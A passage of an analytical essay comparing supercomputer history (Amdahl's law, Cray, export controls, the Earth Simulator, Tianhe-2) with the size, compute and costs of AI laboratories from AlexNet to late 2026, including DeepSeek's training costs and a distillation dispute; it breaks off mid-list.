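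The best spending of the period was less ambitious. In 1982 a panel under the mathematician Peter Lax warned that American university scientists had almost no access to supercomputers, and pointed to Japan's progress. The National Science Foundation, which funds much university research, then paid for five supercomputer centres and a network to connect them. That network grew into a main part of the early internet. Students and staff at the Illinois centre wrote Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular. Fear of Japan helped secure the money, but the centres succeeded because many scientists needed them.

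### Parallel speed-up and Amdahl's law

Almost all the supercomputers in that contest were vector machines like the Cray-1, with a few very fast, custom-designed processors. The alternative was parallel computing with large numbers of cheap processors, each working on its own part of a problem.

The speed-up of a parallel computer is the time a program takes on one processor divided by the time it takes on all of them. Amdahl's law, which also explained why the STAR-100 disappointed its buyers, puts a limit on it. If a fraction s of the work has to run one step at a time, and N processors divide the rest perfectly, then

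speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds on one processor, and 1 second of that work cannot be split among several. Sixteen processors finish in 1 + 99/16, or about 7.2 seconds, a speed-up of 14. With 1,024 processors the time falls to about 1.1 seconds, a speed-up of 91, so 64 times as many processors run the program less than seven times as fast. The speed-up can never exceed 100, however many processors are added, because the 1 second remains.

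In the mid-1980s, two companies announced far larger machines. Thinking Machines, supported by DARPA, had one with 65,536 very simple processors, and nCUBE had one with 1,024 microprocessors. Alan Karp of IBM publicly bet $100 that nobody would achieve a speed-up of more than 200 on real scientific work. By Amdahl's law, beating that figure required a program in which less than 0.5 per cent of the work could not be divided among processors. Gustafson and Mullin (2017) recall in *Tensors Come of Age* that Gordon Bell turned the wager into an annual award for the best speed-up, now the Gordon Bell Prize.

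Cray was sceptical too. In his keynote speech at the first Supercomputing Conference in 1988, he said he might consider combining up to 16 processors, the number he planned for the Cray-3. He had reason to be cautious, since he had failed to make four processors work together in the CDC 8600. Jack Worlton, the Los Alamos scientist who had judged Stretch harshly, wrote an article dismissing the whole approach as a bandwagon.

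Weeks before Cray's speech, researchers at Sandia, another US weapons laboratory, had measured speed-ups of about a thousand in several of the Energy Department's own programs on an nCUBE with 1,024 processors. They had not yet published the results. John Gustafson was one of the researchers, so he has an interest in telling the story as a victory, but the Sandia group did win the first Gordon Bell Prize.

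The group's results were consistent with Amdahl's law, but the group changed what it held constant. Amdahl's formula assumes that a faster computer will do the same job in less time, whereas a physicist with a faster computer usually wants a finer mesh. If the divisible work in the example above grows 1,024 times while the indivisible second stays the same, the large machine takes 1 + 99 = 100 seconds. One processor would need 1 + 99 × 1,024 = 101,377 seconds, so the speed-up is 1,014. The Sandia researchers also ran problems of fixed size and gained a speed-up of more than 500, well past Karp's limit.

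This reasoning does not fit every job, because some, such as a forecast that must be ready by morning, have a fixed size or deadline. The formula also leaves out the time processors take to exchange results. In a bomb or weather calculation, each processor needs values from the edges of its neighbours' cells at every step, so a slow network leaves thousands of processors waiting.

### Why cheap chips won

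Sandia's result showed that large numbers of processors could work, but price did more to persuade people to buy them. A company that spends $100 million designing a processor and sells 1,000 of them in supercomputers has to earn $100,000 from each just to cover the design. A company that spends the same on a personal computer chip and sells ten million has to earn only $10 from each, and it can also afford to design a better chip every two years.

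Intel's Pentium Pro, which brought Robert Tomasulo's method from the IBM Model 91 back into use, was one of these mass-produced processors. Sandia's ASCI Red used more than 9,000 of them, and late in 1996 it became the first computer to sustain over a teraFLOPS on the standard test for supercomputers. By then Cray Computer Corporation had gone bankrupt after installing only one Cray-3.

Vector machines remained easier to program and were often much faster on weather and climate work. In 1996 the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, which had bought one of the earliest 6600s and an early Cray-1, chose an NEC vector computer. Cray Research complained that NEC was selling below cost, and US officials imposed a duty of 454 per cent on NEC's supercomputers in 1997. The duty protected Cray Research at the expense of American climate scientists, because the centre did not get the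 NEC machine.

### Export limits after the 6600

Exports to Communist countries raised simpler questions than exports for an ally's weapons work, and officials could set numerical limits on them. In the 1960s Washington objected to British and French plans to sell computer technology to Eastern Europe. The State Department's *Current Economic Developments* records that Washington raised the matter in the allies' export committee but chose not to use its own laws to stop the sales. Later, in *U.S. Policy on the Export of Computers to Communist Countries*, a memorandum in the CIA's archive, the President raised the maximum speed for the easier licensing procedure from 8 million to 32 million bits a second.

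Any fixed threshold went out of date as ordinary computers got faster. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. OKs Mainframe Sale to Soviets* (1990), Control Data received permission in August 1990 to ship six large computers, worth $32 million in all, to the Soviet Union to analyse the safety of its nuclear power stations. The company said that no Western country had sent more powerful computers there.

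India's case makes American export controls harder to judge. Washington held up the sale of Cray machines to India because it feared they would be used for weapons work, and in 1988 India set up a centre to build its own parallel computer from imported microprocessors. When a later Cray sale collapsed, the American arms-control campaigner Gary Milhollin argued that the policy had been vindicated because India had to build its own. By that reasoning, the controls succeed whether the buyer goes without or builds a replacement. A better test is how good the replacement is and how long it takes to build. India finished its first machine in 1991, and it was useful but slower than the best American computers.

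Mass-produced chips also made export controls harder to enforce. A 6600 weighed several tons and came with Control Data's engineers, but a dealer could buy an IBM machine of the 1990s, built from the same processors as a workstation, and ship it on. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says "No" to Supercomputers for Russia's Nuclear Weapon Labs* describes applications in the 1990s to sell Russia a $3.8 million Convex computer and an IBM SP2. The SP2 was for Arzamas-16, the town where Soviet scientists had built their first bombs. Officials objected, but Arzamas-16 obtained IBM machines anyway, and in 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to illegal exports and paid $8.5 million.

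### The Earth Simulator

In 2002 a Japanese vector machine again became the fastest computer in the world. NEC built the Earth Simulator, which had 5,120 vector processors, for climate and earthquake research. It sustained 35.9 teraFLOPS on the standard test, about five times as much as the best machine at the American weapons laboratories. Japanese agencies paid about 60 billion yen for it, which published sources convert to between about $350 million and $500 million.

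The Earth Simulator's advantage was greater on scientific programs than on the Linpack test. An atmospheric model ran on it at 26.6 teraFLOPS, 65 per cent of its peak speed, and won a Gordon Bell Prize. Scientific programs on American machines with mass-produced processors often reached only 5 or 10 per cent of peak. Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist who helps to compile the list of the fastest supercomputers, compared the shock to that of the Soviet satellite Sputnik and called the machine "Computenik".

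Congress passed a law in 2004 to pay for leading computers open to scientists outside the weapons programme. DARPA had already begun a programme to develop machines that were easier to use, and in 2006 it awarded IBM $244 million and Cray, the successor to Cray Research, $250 million. IBM later withdrew from the largest computer it had planned to build with this technology, at the University of Illinois, because it would cost too much. Cray used its award to develop a product that many laboratories bought.

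IBM had begun the research that led to the Earth Simulator's successor, Blue Gene, in 1999. In November 2004 an unfinished Blue Gene/L for Livermore reached 70.7 teraFLOPS with 32,768 small processors, which ran at only 700 megahertz to save electricity and space. IBM regained first place with large numbers of cheap, slow processors, the approach that Cray and Karp had doubted.

The American money was mostly well spent, because the new centres gave scientists in many fields access to leading machines, which was a better reason for the spending than chasing first place. The Japanese money was also well spent, judging by the climate research that the Earth Simulator made possible, but NEC found few foreign buyers for its vector supercomputers. Japan's next two machines to rank as the world's fastest, the K computer and Fugaku, used general-purpose processors from Fujitsu.

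### Tianhe-2 and the chips China had to replace

China took first place in June 2013 with Tianhe-2, which its National University of Defense Technology had built with 80,000 Intel processors. The university planned to raise the machine's peak speed from about 55 petaFLOPS to about 100 with newer Intel chips. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put the university and three Chinese supercomputer centres on its list of restricted buyers, saying they were believed to take part in "nuclear explosive activities". The department refused Intel a licence for the upgrade.

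The university designed a replacement, the Matrix-2000, which does most of the arithmetic while ordinary Intel processors run the rest of each program. The upgraded Tianhe-2A had about the planned peak speed but arrived about three years late. In 2018 it sustained 61 petaFLOPS on the standard test. Another Chinese group's machine, Sunway TaihuLight, had already taken first place in June 2016 at 93 petaFLOPS, using only Chinese processors. Its designers had been working on their own processors for years, so the ban cannot have been their main reason for using them, but it gave Chinese officials a strong argument for funding more of them.

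TaihuLight was impressive on the standard test but weak at moving data. On a second test, more like many scientific programs, it reached less than 0.5 per cent of its peak speed. The ban delayed one Chinese machine by about three years and left China with processors that were harder to use, while Intel lost a large customer.

The United States gained less from the same Intel product line than it had expected. In April 2015, the month the ban became public, the Energy Department announced Aurora, a $200 million computer for its Argonne laboratory, which was to use the next generation of the chips China had wanted. Intel cancelled that generation in 2017, and Argonne installed a completely different Aurora in 2023. Lockwood, an engineer who worked on national supercomputers and then on Microsoft's machines for training AI, writes that Intel had also cancelled the new machine's parts as products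 before it entered production.

Alarm at the Chinese machines helped win about $1.8 billion for the Exascale Computing Project, which rewrote scientific software for much faster computers. In May 2022 Oak Ridge's Frontier, bought separately for about $600 million, became the first computer on the public list to pass an exaFLOPS, or a quintillion operations a second. Chinese laboratories had reportedly done so the year before without submitting results. The money was well spent, because scientists will use the new software on many later machines, but it did not give the United States a clear lead over China.

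### The controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department moved from particular buyers to a whole country. It required a licence, which it would normally refuse, to sell China chips above a threshold that combined two measures:

- The chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles had to be at least 4,800. Nvidia's A100, the leading chip for training AI models, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 = 4,992.
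- The chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, which is exactly the A100's rate.

Officials included the second measure, connection speed, because the thousands of chips that train a large model together have to exchange results constantly, and slow connections waste much of their computing capacity. Nvidia quickly offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with links that ran at 400 gigabytes a second. Officials closed that gap a year later by dropping connection speed from the rule.

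The same rules restricted parts for any Chinese supercomputer, defining a supercomputer as a system that could perform at least 100 petaFLOPS on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of a large house. About 10,300 A100s would reach the 64-bit threshold. By 2022 several private companies owned that many, so a definition written with weapons laboratories in mind also covered equipment used for ordinary commercial AI.

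Unlike the refusal to let France have the 6600, the 2022 export controls also covered the tools for making advanced chips and Americans who helped Chinese factories use them. In the 1960s, France could still have tried to buy the same Fairchild transistors as Cray. In 2022 only a few factories could make the best chips, and they depended on equipment from a handful of American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers, so the controls were more likely to cause a long delay. They did not stop Chinese companies such as DeepSeek from training strong models with the chips they had.

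Two months earlier, Congress had passed the CHIPS Act, which provided $39 billion to subsidise chip factories in the United States. Taiwan's TSMC later began making advanced chips in Arizona. Reducing dependence on Taiwan is easier to justify than matching a rival's computer, because the factories are useful even if China never catches up. But the Act dealt with the supply of chips, and by then companies were paying for the chips themselves.

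### Who sets the pace now

The weapons laboratories influenced the 1960s market because they wanted the fastest machines and would pay for the first one. Reed, Gannon and Dongarra (2022), in *Reinventing High Performance Computing*, write that for sixty years almost all the fastest supercomputers were built in the United States for its national laboratories. This overlooks the Japanese and Chinese machines but describes the American side well. Reed and his colleagues also argue that smartphones and cloud services, which rent out computers over the internet, now dominate computing, while the cost of the largest scientific machines strains even the US government's budget.

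The change came from mass production. Once supercomputers used the same chips as other computers, the companies that bought the most chips had the most influence over what manufacturers designed. Those companies also learned to design their own chips. Reed notes in the February 2026 essay *HPC In An AI World* that Google built seven generations of its AI processor while the Exascale Computing Project was running. Reed calls scientific computing an "accidental passenger" in the market for fast chips and writes that "we in HPC are poor and our market is small".

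Frontier drew about 21 megawatts for its record run, and Reed writes that AI companies now measure their data centres in gigawatts. One gigawatt would power nearly fifty Frontiers. He puts AI investment in the hundreds of billions of dollars, which even the largest national governments would find hard to match.

Scientists still benefit from AI companies' spending on chips, as they did when personal computer sales paid for better microprocessors. In 2017 Gustafson and Mullin expected AI to help scientific computing, because AI companies would pay for chips that spend less time moving data by keeping it close to the arithmetic. Reed is more worried about precision. AI models can work with 16-bit numbers or shorter ones, but many physical simulations need 64 bits, because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. If chipmakers leave out 64-bit circuits to save space, a weapons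 or climate laboratory may have to buy a chip that suits it badly or change its methods.

Reed wants governments to respond by coordinating and investing on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. Lockwood disagrees. He writes that those projects had a definite goal and needed a definite amount of work, whereas computing is more like a reserve of oil that nobody has decided how to use. He also doubts that governments should pay for special scientific hardware, and thinks scientists should adapt their methods to what the AI market produces. Lockwood now works for a company that sells data storage to that market, so he gains if scientists follow his advice.

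Even so, the earlier races support Lockwood's objection to spending without a definite use. The Earth Simulator and the American university centres had scientists waiting to use them, whereas the Fifth Generation project and the Plan Calcul's large computer were meant to catch up with a rival and had no customer who needed the result. Lockwood also argues that governments should worry less about announcing thousands of new chips and more about keeping their researchers, many of whom have left for companies with far more computing power.

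## Small and large AI laboratories, 2012 to 2026

Several of the companies that now hire researchers away from government laboratories began as very small groups. The staff numbers and computing power in each case don't fully support the common account of their early history, in which, as in the story of the CDC 6600, a few good engineers beat a much larger rival.

### Three people and two graphics cards

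In 2012 three people at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, a neural network that identifies objects in photographs. Nearly all AI laboratories now train neural networks. Ilya Sutskever, a graduate student, persuaded another student, Alex Krizhevsky, to write AlexNet, and Geoffrey Hinton supervised them. Krizhevsky trained it in his bedroom at his parents' house, according to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*.

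AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest for image recognition. It failed to put the right label among its five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the pictures, against 26.2 per cent for the next entry. The final training run took five to six days on two Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), video-game chips that sold for about $500 each. The pair could have done at most about 1.5 × 10^18 operations in that time.

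Krizhevsky had spent a year adjusting and retraining the network. Running without a break, the computer could have completed about 65 runs as long as the final one in that time.

The team could be so small because other people had done the expensive work. ImageNet's creators had paid tens of thousands of online workers to label its pictures, and Nvidia had made its chips easy to program for uses other than games. Cray's laboratory had similarly relied on Fairchild's transistors. Most of AlexNet's competitors were also university groups, so its makers did not beat a large organisation. The Computer History Museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* records that Google later bought the company the three of them had started.

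### OpenAI and Google

Sutskever left Google to become research director of OpenAI, which started as a non-profit in December 2015 with nine researchers and engineers. Donors promised it $1 billion. Its founders wanted a counterweight to Google, which had bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014.

OpenAI built its best-known products on an invention from Google. In 2017 eight Google researchers published the transformer, a type of neural network that calculates how each word in a text relates to the others. Its training can be split efficiently across many chips, so a laboratory with more compute can train a larger one. Google trained its biggest early version in three and a half days on eight GPUs.

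OpenAI committed itself to scaling up the design. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and built it a computer with 10,000 GPUs. In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in a paper with 31 authors. Training it took about 3 × 10^23 operations, at least roughly 200,000 times as many as AlexNet's final training run.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and had about 375 employees two months later. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had 190,000, but most of them did not work on AI, just as most of IBM's staff had never worked on a supercomputer. Although OpenAI had few employees, it was training its models on one of the largest machines in the world.

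Google was slower mainly because it had more to lose. It had shown a similar chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021, but had let the public try only a few narrow demonstrations. A chatbot's mistakes could damage Google's reputation, and people who got answers from a chatbot might stop clicking on the advertisements beside its search results. IBM had protected System/360's prices for much the same reason.

In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, but a promotional answer contained an error about a space telescope. Alphabet's shares lost about $100 billion in value in a day. In April Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, under DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis.

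Watson had responded to Cray by setting up a small, separate laboratory, whereas Google combined two large ones and gave them one main product, the Gemini models. Google's approach worked much better than ACS had. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" of his own after Gemini 3 scored above OpenAI's models on many tests. Google had caught up in three years, as IBM had caught up with the makers of the UNIVAC.

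### What DeepSeek's $5.576 million paid for

A memo leaked from Google in May 2023 argued, "We Have No Moat", meaning that free models would take away any lasting advantage over competitors. Quartz thought that DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, had proved the memo right. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. It released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model that writes out its working before it answers, in January 2025. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day fall in history.

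Investors were reacting partly to the reported cost of training V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives it as $5.576 million, which is the number of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour) multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

| Stage | What the model learns | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | To predict text, from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
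| Context extension | To handle longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | To follow instructions and reason better | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, newer Nvidia chips for China with slow connections like the A800's. Dividing the total GPU-hours by 2,048 gives 1,361 hours, or about 57 days.

Some people doubted that such a good model could need so little computing, but the number of hours is believable. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, divided into many parts of which only a few work on any one token. It has 671 billion adjustable values but uses only 37 billion at a time. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active value per token:

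6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Divided by the GPU-hours for pre-training, this is about 340 trillion operations a second per chip. An H800 can do almost 2,000 trillion a second on the 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek used for much of the work, so the chips had to reach only about a sixth of their peak speed, which is unremarkable.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to reach a similar estimate of 2.9 × 10^24 operations and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper chip time. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists figures of the same order for other developers' models, with 2.1 million GPU-hours for OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model and about 6 million for Apertus, a Swiss model that uses all of its 70 billion adjustable values on every token. These checks still depend on DeepSeek's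 own token count, which outsiders cannot verify, though they can count V3's adjustable values because DeepSeek published them.

DeepSeek stated that the total leaves out earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. It also leaves out salaries, and it uses a $2 rental price rather than the cost of buying the chips. If each H800 cost $30,000, the 2,048 chips cost $61 million, eleven times the published figure, not counting servers and networking.

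The company's total hardware is much less certain. Its engineers had described a cluster of 10,000 older Nvidia A100s, so with the H800s it had access to at least about 12,000 chips. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to around 50,000 newer chips and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data-labelling company Scale AI, also said 50,000, but Scale's customers included DeepSeek's American competitors. Liang had said that a shortage of the best chips was holding the company back.

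Two months after V3's release, DeepSeek published a daily cost of $87,072 for the GPUs that answered its users, according to Freethink's *How DeepSeek rewrote the rules of the AI race*. At $2 an hour, that is about 1,800 chips running around the clock, nearly as many as trained V3. This makes the minimum look low, though it cannot confirm the 50,000. V3's final training run took less than 3 per cent of a year's available chip time if DeepSeek had 12,000 chips, and well under 1 per cent if it had 50,000.

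Quartz and *Rethinking Distributed Computing for the AI Era*, in Communications of the ACM, both compare the $5.6 million with more than $100 million for GPT-4. The comparison is poor because Altman had said only that GPT-4 cost "more than" $100 million, without saying what the figure covered, and OpenAI had trained it in 2022 on older chips.

### How small DeepSeek was, and how far it got

Freethink's article also recalls a 2023 talk in India at which Altman called it futile for a small team with little money to compete with OpenAI in building such models. It argues that DeepSeek proved him wrong. But DeepSeek was neither tiny nor poor. The V3 report names about 200 contributors, 150 of them in research and engineering, and marks about ten as having left. The team was about six times the size of Cray's laboratory, though still much smaller than its American rivals. Its engineers did impressive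 work to keep 2,048 chips with slow connections busy.

V3 also did not lead its field as the 6600 had. Control Data had customers because nobody else sold anything as fast, whereas DeepSeek judged V3 comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which OpenAI and Anthropic had released in May and June 2024. A chart by the blogger yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, places V3 level with an older model, Claude 3 Opus, and so 9.8 months behind. DeepSeek had shown that a company could follow the leaders at a modest cost for the final training run.

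### The distillation dispute

Following a leading laboratory is cheaper if its model supplies some of the training material. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker "student" model on answers from a stronger "teacher" model. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and made 10,750 training examples for a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes this and similar projects, based on more than 300 Chinese documents. Distillation is legal and common, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

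In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of distilling US companies' AI models on an industrial scale. In their joint advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure misleading because, they said, it leaves out "the true cost of the data" the company had taken.

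The agencies' own list of models does little to support their argument about DeepSeek's costs. They name twelve American models that they say DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, but at least eight were released after both. One of the eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out at the end of September 2025, which is also after the "mid-2025" date the agencies give for the end of the campaign. The accusation may be true of the improved versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released during 2025, but the $5.576 million figure was for the original V3, released in December 2024.

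The price of the data would have added little to DeepSeek's total. The agencies write that the six companies together extracted billions of tokens. Quartz gives the price of OpenAI's latest model in January 2025 as $15 per million tokens. At that price, 10 billion tokens would cost $150,000, or less than 3 per cent of DeepSeek's total. The stronger complaint is that DeepSeek benefited from research that OpenAI had paid for. Cray had similarly learned from Control Data's expensive STAR-100 when designing the Cray-1, though without breaking any terms of use.

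DeepSeek has acknowledged that it benefited indirectly from OpenAI's models. In a paper on R1 in *Nature* in September 2025, it wrote that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers from those models, but that it had not collected them on purpose. It put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000.

China's foreign ministry urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to Chan's request for comment. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use and accused Washington of a double standard. Chen and Li object that the agencies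 published no evidence. The agencies may have evidence they cannot publish, which outsiders cannot assess.

According to Reuters, a US official said that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The second view fits V3 better, because teacher models' answers can improve a model's skills but do not make thousands of chips work together efficiently. Outside researchers could also study V3's design for themselves. AsiaOne also notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced computing.

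### GPT-4.5, the large model that OpenAI withdrew

A month after R1, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model until then. In a recorded discussion that April, OpenAI staff said the project had taken about two years and hundreds of people. They thought five to ten people could by then retrain GPT-4. If they are right, the number of people needed to build a model depends heavily on whether somebody has already built one like it. This would help explain how DeepSeek could follow with 150 researchers and engineers.

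OpenAI charged $150 per million tokens of GPT-4.5's output, 15 times the price of its standard model, GPT-4o. In April it told developers that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 because the new, much cheaper GPT-4.1 did as well on many tasks. Developers lost access in July, although some ChatGPT subscribers could use the model for longer. Stretch had faced similar competition from IBM's cheaper 7090.

Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, concludes that AI no longer needs bigger supercomputers. He argues that Microsoft and OpenAI spent billions on a giant computer and a giant model that "wasn't very good", while OpenAI's first reasoning model impressed people after training on a smaller machine. He does not name the giant model, but the dates and price he gives fit only GPT-4.5. Lockwood was still at Microsoft while OpenAI was preparing it.

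Lockwood is right that GPT-4.5 was poor value, and he saw the practical difficulties first-hand. New chips fail in ways nobody has seen before, so specialists have to watch a long run day and night. His other evidence is weaker. He infers from the price that a single copy of the model needed about 120 GPUs, 15 times as many as GPT-4o. But OpenAI charged 30 times its GPT-4o price for input and 15 times for output, so its prices did not follow hardware costs closely. He also infers the size of the machine behind the reasoning model from release dates and from Microsoft's silence about a second giant computer.

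The comparison between the two models also mixes up size and method. GPT-4.5 was large and had no reasoning training, while the reasoning model was smaller and had a lot of it. To find out whether size still helped, OpenAI would have had to give both the same training. Laboratories later built very large reasoning models. The investor Tunguz says Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion adjustable values, more than four times as many as V3. He attributes the jump in ability of that year's leading American models partly to training on Nvidia's newer chips. If K3 is a mixture of experts like V3, only a small part of it works on each token, so a model can grow without becoming 15 times as expensive to run. Lockwood's prediction of smaller models has not come true, though his point about the cost of using them has influenced how developers build large ones.

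Lockwood describes another use for a large machine, which is to finish a training run sooner. A run that takes a month on 10,000 GPUs takes about three days on 100,000. Both use the same number of GPU-hours, but the laboratory with the larger machine learns ten times sooner whether an idea works. He found this pattern in data from about two dozen training runs, which suggests that more chips give a laboratory an advantage even if it doesn't use them to train a bigger model.

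Both projects belonged to OpenAI, so GPT-4.5 is not evidence that small teams do better. OpenAI could afford to try two approaches and keep the one that sold, as Cray Research could when it had both Cray's group and Chen's.

### Meta's small superintelligence group

Among American companies, Meta had the most to lose from DeepSeek's success, because its Llama models were the best-known open-weight models. Developers of such models publish the weights, the values learned in training, so that anyone can download and run them. *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source* (Goldman, 2025) relayed reports that Meta had set up four "war rooms" of engineers to respond. Llama 4 disappointed many developers when it came out in April 2025. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models himself, includes four versions of Llama up to July 2024 and none after that in his timeline of important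 open-weight releases (*Open Language Models*, Lambert, 2026).

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as its chief AI officer. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, some with pay packages reportedly worth over $100 million. He put a few dozen of them into a separate group inside a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In July he told investors he had become more convinced that small teams of very talented people were the best way to do frontier research. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the wider division but none from the small group. Wang explained in a memo that with fewer people, decisions would need fewer conversations, which is Fred Brooks's argument about communication in large teams.

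Meta's experiment resembles IBM's ACS laboratory more closely than any other recent case. A very large company had lost ground, and its chief executive handpicked a small group, paid for the best people and protected it from the rest of the organisation. Meta's group has done better than ACS so far. It released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, less than a year after it began, whereas ACS never finished a machine. But Muse Spark did not take the lead, and by December Amazon had the strongest American open-weight model.

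Meta is one of Nvidia's largest customers, so compute was not the obstacle. The group also had money and a single goal, so the result counts against the idea that a small team with these advantages is enough. But it is still early, since Google needed almost three years after merging its laboratories to worry OpenAI.

### Moonshot and DeepSeek in 2026

Chinese laboratories now best fit the small-team story. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up founded in 2023, had about 300 employees at the start of 2026, according to press reports. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models that spring. yaroslavvb puts the strongest, V4 Pro, 2.2 months behind the first proprietary model to reach its level, the smallest gap in the chart. The gap for the earlier V3 had been the widest. Both laboratories publish their models' weights, so independent testers can run the models themselves instead of relying on the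 companies' scores.

The models have also become more useful. In August, SemiAnalysis judged that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, were good enough for real work, unlike R1.

The NSA, CISA and FBI attribute part of Moonshot's progress to distillation, writing that it used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had about five weeks. That is long enough to use Fable 5's answers in the last stage of training, but probably not to build a model of K3's size around them. K3's score also matched one that another proprietary model had reached weeks before Fable 5 came out.

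Moonshot published the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured its lag from the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored as high to the day the weights came out. The lag was 64 days, counted from Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.1. By the same method, DeepSeek-R1 had been 130 days behind and Kimi K3 95 days. Moonshot had been selling access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October, though, so the company itself was about 52 days behind.

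### Where the laboratories stood in December 2026

On 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 points on the index Raschka used, the highest of any publicly available model. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second to it overall in mid-November. Google was the third company with models at this level. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a score that Anthropic had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

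How far open models lag behind depends on the test. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, which combines many tests. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated the gap in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) from the length of the tasks that models can finish. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking and computer security. *How far behind are open models?* compares tests with public questions and tests with secret ones.

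| Comparison | What it covers | How far behind the best open-weight models were |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | A broad index of test scores | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Epoch's own combined index | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can finish | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Computer security | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
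| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with secret questions | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between public and secret questions matters most. Public questions and their answers can end up in a model's training data, by accident or on purpose, and a developer can tune a model to do well on well-known tests. Distillation probably has a similar effect, because it improves the particular skills that a developer asks the teacher model about. The open-weight models therefore probably trail in general ability by more than the three months Raschka found.

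The leading laboratories have far more staff than the ones following them. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year. Google's 2025 paper on Gemini 2.5 named more than 3,000 contributors, about 15 times as many as the V3 report. Anthropic began in 2021 with seven founders who had left OpenAI, and had more than 2,000 employees by late 2025. Laboratories rarely publish current counts. The employee totals also include sales and support staff, so the gap between research teams may be smaller.

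Anthropic is the best recent support for the small-team claim, because its founders left OpenAI and later overtook it. But by the time Anthropic led the rankings, it was no longer small, and Amazon and Google had invested billions of dollars in it. OpenAI had also grown into a large organisation before Google caught up with it. Moonshot and DeepSeek have stayed much smaller, and their models have trailed the leaders' by a few months. None of those models has yet taken first place on a broad index from the large laboratories, the way Cray's CDC 6600 took first place from IBM.

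Raschka also points out that the proprietary laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released. The index cannot show how far ahead those unreleased models are.

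## Where the comparison with AI laboratories holds and where it fails

The argument from the CDC 6600 to AI laboratories has four steps:

1. A laboratory of 34 people beat a company with thousands of engineers.
2. The laboratory won because it was small and worked on one machine.
3. AI laboratories face the same kind of problem as Cray's laboratory did.
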